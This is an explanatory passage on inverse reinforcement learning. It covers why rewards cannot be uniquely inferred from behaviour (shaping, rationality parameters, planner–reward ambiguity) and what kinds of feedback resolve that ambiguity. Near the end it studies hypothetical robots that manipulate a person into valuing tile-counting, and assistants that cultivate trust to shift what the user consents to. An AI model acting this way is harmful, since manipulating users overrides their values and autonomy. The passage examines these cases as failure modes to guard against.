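Suppose someone on a sofa can stay there, which is worth 0, or walk to the kitchen, where there is coffee. A reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much. If they dislike the walk (−0.8) and want the coffee (2), going is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. If they enjoy the walk (1) and don't care about coffee (0), going is also worth 1. At β = 1, they walk with probability 0.73 in either case, so watching them on more mornings won't reveal whether they want the coffee or enjoy the walk.

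The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The designer can choose any number Φ for each state, except that it must be 0 where the episode ends. Here Φ is 2 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, so walking gains 1.8 and drinking the coffee loses 2. Whatever shaping adds on the way into a state, it takes back on the way out. Every action in a given state therefore changes in value by the same amount, −Φ(s). This leaves the best action unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, and it cancels out of the Boltzmann formula.

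Under the Boltzmann formula, a person's choices also determine only the product of β and the scale of the reward. If β = 2 and coffee is worth 1 more than tea, the person chooses coffee with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If β = 1 and coffee is worth 2 more, the probability is again 0.88. The choices therefore can't distinguish a fairly careful person with a mild preference from a more careless person with a strong one.

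Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, a wrong β changes only the scale of the learned reward, so the robot still ranks all policies correctly. A wrong β did harm in the previous section because the robot had seen only one action and couldn't rescale the reward. The scale matters when the robot has to compare the reward with something else, such as another housemate's preferences or the nuisance of answering a question.

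### What a change of surroundings adds

The sofa problem arises because the robot can't separate what an action is worth now from what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much of the reward this leaves undetermined. They use a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the person gets a small bonus for varying their choices. In a kitchen with 200 states and three actions in each, the reward consists of 600 numbers. The probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to one, so behaviour provides only 400 independent numbers. That leaves 200 undetermined, one for each state, which correspond to how much the person values being in that state.

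We can identify a person's values by watching the same person in settings where actions have different consequences or later rewards count differently. The table gives the probability of walking to the kitchen at β = 1.

| Situation | Wants the coffee | Enjoys the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Later rewards count 0.5 times as much, not 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| The coffee machine is broken | 0.31 | 0.73 |

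Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, provided they differ in the right way. In the 200-state kitchen, adding a second environment gives the robot 600 equations for 400 unknowns, which are the values of each state in each environment. But *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the reward stays ambiguous if different shapings in the two environments can produce the same result. For example, the robot would learn nothing new from a second flat with a sofa, a walk and a working coffee machine.

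The environments also have to differ enough. If the discount factor changed only from 0.9 to 0.89, the coffee lover would walk with probability 0.727 instead of 0.731, and the robot would need roughly 50,000 mornings to detect the difference.

A robot that can design the test needs far less data. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the robot add a known reward or penalty to each state and see what a perfectly rational person does. Suppose staying in the kitchen is worth 0.3 to someone, on a scale from −1 to 1, and they can always leave for a room worth 0. With no penalty they stay, so the kitchen is worth at least 0. With a penalty of 0.5 they leave, so it is worth at most 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 they stay, so it is worth at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the range, so after seven the robot knows the value to within 0.01. The robot can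 test every state at once, so a larger house doesn't need more demonstrations.

This works because the penalties have known units, which also fixes the scale of the person's values. But it relies on the strong assumption that the person always correctly weighs an artificial penalty of 0.25 against what they value in the kitchen.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data from demonstrations and other sources would leave undetermined about a reward, and for which purposes that ambiguity is harmless. They group together all the rewards that would produce the same data. The data are good enough for a given purpose if rewards in the same group always lead to the same result.

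The table assumes that the robot's model of the person, including β, is right and that the robot will act in the environment where it learned.

| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined | Always enough to find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfectly rational person | Nearly everything except which actions are best in the states they visit | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its chance outcomes | Yes |
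| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Only the reward for events that can't happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of short clips | The scale, and in some environments everything about single-step rewards except their order and which are zero | No |
| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories | The scale, and shaping with the same Φ at every starting state | Yes |
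| Exact scores for complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state | Yes |

(Feedback on complete trajectories, and demonstrations, also leave open the reward in places nobody can reach.)

Pushes and stops don't have their own rows because, under Jeon and colleagues' rule, they are noisy choices among trajectories. At the same β, they therefore can't determine more than noisy comparisons of those trajectories can.

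Error-free comparisons between certain outcomes show which one a person prefers, but not by how much. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to nothing. A robot can either make tea or try a coffee machine that works half the time and otherwise produces nothing. If coffee is worth 10, tea 4 and nothing 0, the robot should try the machine, which has an expected worth of 5. If tea is worth 6, it should make tea. Error-free comparisons of the drinks are the same in both cases. If the person sometimes made mistakes, those mistakes would reveal the difference, but the robot could also ask an error-free person to choose between tea and a 50% chance of coffee.

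Combining two data sources helps whenever each rules out something the other leaves open. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources share much the same ambiguities in a fixed environment, and they suggest using data from several environments instead.

### How much of the reward an assistant needs

A robot can often find a best policy without knowing the reward, as the last column of the table shows. Amin and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the robot faces the same task every day. After one demonstration by an optimal person, it can copy what it saw without ever needing to know why the person did it.

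In another version of the problem, the robot faces a changing series of tasks it can't choose. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal is noticeably worse than what they would have done. The robot keeps a region of possible values of θ and acts on the centre of the region. After each demonstration, it can discard the half of the region that is inconsistent with what the person did. If θ has d dimensions and the robot may fall short by ε, the number of demonstrations is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), however long the series lasts. The robot may never identify θ, but it can stay wrong only about things that rarely come up.

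On the sofa morning, the robot has a harder problem because it can do things the person can't. If its job is to open the kitchen door, it doesn't matter whether the person wants the coffee or enjoys the walk. But bringing the coffee to the sofa is worth 2 to the coffee lover and nothing to the walker. The guarantees in the table cover a robot that takes over the person's task with the same actions and consequences, but an assistant with abilities of its own has arguably already changed the environment.

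This is less of a problem for an assistance robot, which can ask about the coffee, as the pie robot asked about the filling.

A robot can make worse mistakes when the odds change. Suppose a grinder works nine times in ten and otherwise jams. Someone values a working grinder at 1 and a jam at −1, so pressing the button is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they instead valued a working grinder at −10 and a jam at 98, pressing the button would still be worth −9 + 9.8 = 0.8, and they would behave identically. But with a grinder that jams half the time, pressing the button is worth 0 under the true reward and 44 under the false one. A robot that had learned the false reward would therefore buy whichever grinder jams most often.

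Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the odds, however small, because there is no limit to how extreme the false numbers can be. A change in the discount factor has a similar effect through potential shaping. These are worst cases, and a robot with sensible starting beliefs would be unlikely to conclude that someone loves jams, but it would be relying on those beliefs rather than on the data. The grinder example also requires the reward to vary with an action's outcome, whereas in Cao and colleagues' model the reward depends only on the state and the action.

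### Preferences or way of planning?

So far, we have assumed that the robot knows how the person gets from a reward to an action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It defines a *planner* as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so the planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The robot knows exactly what the person would do in every state and has to work out which planner and reward produced this behaviour.

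It can't. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, since we can choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Three explanations fit any person at all:

| Reading | Reward | How the person plans |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
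| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Does the same things whatever the reward |

If someone reaches for the coffee grinder every morning, a robot could conclude that they want coffee, that they hate it but always fail to avoid it, or that they don't care. Breaking the coffee machine to see how they respond wouldn't show which explanation is right, because each one also fits whatever they do next.

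Nor can the robot avoid the risk of a large loss by acting cautiously. Suppose a drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1. A robot that always makes coffee could lose 2, the most possible, if coffee is worth −1 and tea is worth 1. If it tosses a coin to choose, it could still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward it can't rule out makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

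People often disagree about milder versions of the anti-rational reading, in which someone sometimes acts against their own values, though nobody seriously believes the full version. *Data for IRL*, a forum post about the data needed for value learning, describes an addict who takes a drug while knowing that it harms them. They may value the drug above their health, or a craving may have overridden what they value, and the action is the same in both cases.

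### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists constantly face this sort of problem, because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations. They usually prefer the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward. They show that preferring simpler explanations favours the wrong ones.

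Suppose we have the shortest program for any planner and reward that together fit the person's behaviour. Running that planner on that reward produces the behaviour. With another line or two, we can define a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward, which gives the rational reading in the table. The other two readings are just as easy to construct, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be.

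A sensible explanation is probably longer, because its planner has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer but don't prove it, and their other result doesn't depend on it. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, the program hardly gets longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

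The argument assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0, but they would already have to know the explanation.

### Ways around the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose finding a small set that would let a robot infer the rest.

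Every method described so far already makes such an assumption. Boltzmann rationality, for instance, assumes that people choose better options more often, which rules out all three readings as general accounts of how people plan. The theorem shows that the robot can't check such an assumption by seeing how well it predicts behaviour. Milli and Dragan found that a model of people can predict their behaviour better without inferring what they want any better. Here, two models predict behaviour perfectly but differ on everything the person wants.

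Another approach is to measure the planner when the reward is known. Ghosal and colleagues told people what to aim for and fitted β to their behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the designer learns the reward from the instructions rather than from behaviour. But the approach assumes that people plan for their own goals as they do for assigned ones, which is doubtful for something like a craving. Learning a whole planner this way is also harder than fitting one number. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried it in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties.

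A robot might also look at *how* someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls even though he has been betting very confidently. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below. For a human Alice, we would need further assumptions to identify which brain activity represents "chance of winning".

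### How nearly right the model has to be

If a robot has to assume a planner, a nearly correct assumption should ideally lead it to a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate worked out when this happens, again with unlimited data.

A model of perfect rationality allows for no error at all, while the Boltzmann model allows for some. If the robot only needs to find a best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who chooses the best action more often than any other in every state, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. If the robot needs to rank all policies correctly, the value of β can be wrong, but the rest of the model must be right.

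Under either model, a robot that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong rewards. Suppose the person on the sofa has a discount factor of 0.5. The walk is worth −0.8 to them and the coffee 2, so going to get the coffee is worth −0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. A robot that knows the coffee is worth 2 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the walk is worth 0.2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6, twice as unpleasant as it really is. If the robot knew less about the coffee, its error could be larger. Skalse and Abate measure error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, the largest possible difference. They prove that with even a tiny mistake about the discount factor, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

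People's behaviour can also mislead a robot about their values when they are mistaken about what their actions lead to. *Data for IRL* gives the example of someone who takes a longer route because they don't know about a shortcut. A robot that assumes they know about it will infer that they like something along the longer route.

Designers are likely to make both kinds of mistake. All the standard models assume that people discount at a constant rate, but there is a good deal of evidence that they don't, and people are often wrong about the world. These results rule out a guarantee that inference will succeed, but they don't show that it usually fails. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a rough model of a person's bias was often much better than none. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can ruin the inference, but they note that their proof requires people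 to be almost indifferent to everything, which is unlikely. They recommend testing learned rewards carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data.

### Is there a fixed reward to find?

All these results assume that the person has a reward function. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that people may not have one, and that any method aiming for a fixed formal description of human values, including assistance games, will therefore be unreliable in highly capable systems.

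The argument rests partly on David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what ought to be. A person's choice may express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that we can't avoid this problem by assuming that people have a utility function and using the data only to estimate it, because that assumption is itself a claim about values. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, since they cite Hume for the same purpose, but they see the problem as a reason to choose the assumptions well.

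Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no reward function can represent a person's values completely. Some methods respond by keeping several objectives and discarding only the options that are worse than another on every one. Spizzirri objects that the robot must still pick one of the remaining options by weighing the values against each other, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person, and that asking about every decision is impractical. This objection is serious for a system that moderates millions of posts, but it seems weaker for a household robot, which rarely has to trade liberty against equality and can ask when it does.

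Spizzirri also argues that values change their meaning as AI systems change the world. For example, we might train an assistant to act only with its user's consent, defined as explicit approval. If the assistant learns to cultivate the user's trust, the user may approve things they would once have refused. The usual reply is that the robot should keep learning, and Spizzirri largely accepts this. On this view, the danger comes from descriptions of values that are no longer updated, though fixed descriptions are often adequate for limited tools under supervision.

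Most of the robots described so far keep learning, but they assume that θ never changes. A designer can let θ vary with time and context, but only within limits, because if θ could differ at every moment, the robot could explain any action as what the person wanted just then. That would again treat every action as rational. *Data for IRL* suggests gathering fresh data from many contexts and using what other people value as a starting point, since people share many values.

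A robot that allows for changing values also has to decide how to interpret changes that it causes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that assigns a small probability, say 5%, to the hypothesis that whatever a person pursues is what they truly want, even after the robot has manipulated them. Suppose ordinary help is worth 10. The robot could instead persuade the person to care only about counting tiles, which would be worth 300 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Persuasion has an expected worth of 0.05 × 300 = 15, which is more than 10, so the robot chooses it.

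Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect when a robot has overridden a person by measuring how badly the person's new behaviour serves their original reward. But by that measure, a robot that leaves someone with their ordinary biases also counts as overriding them, because it could have made them perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model cannot yet represent a person's mental integrity or right to decide for themselves.
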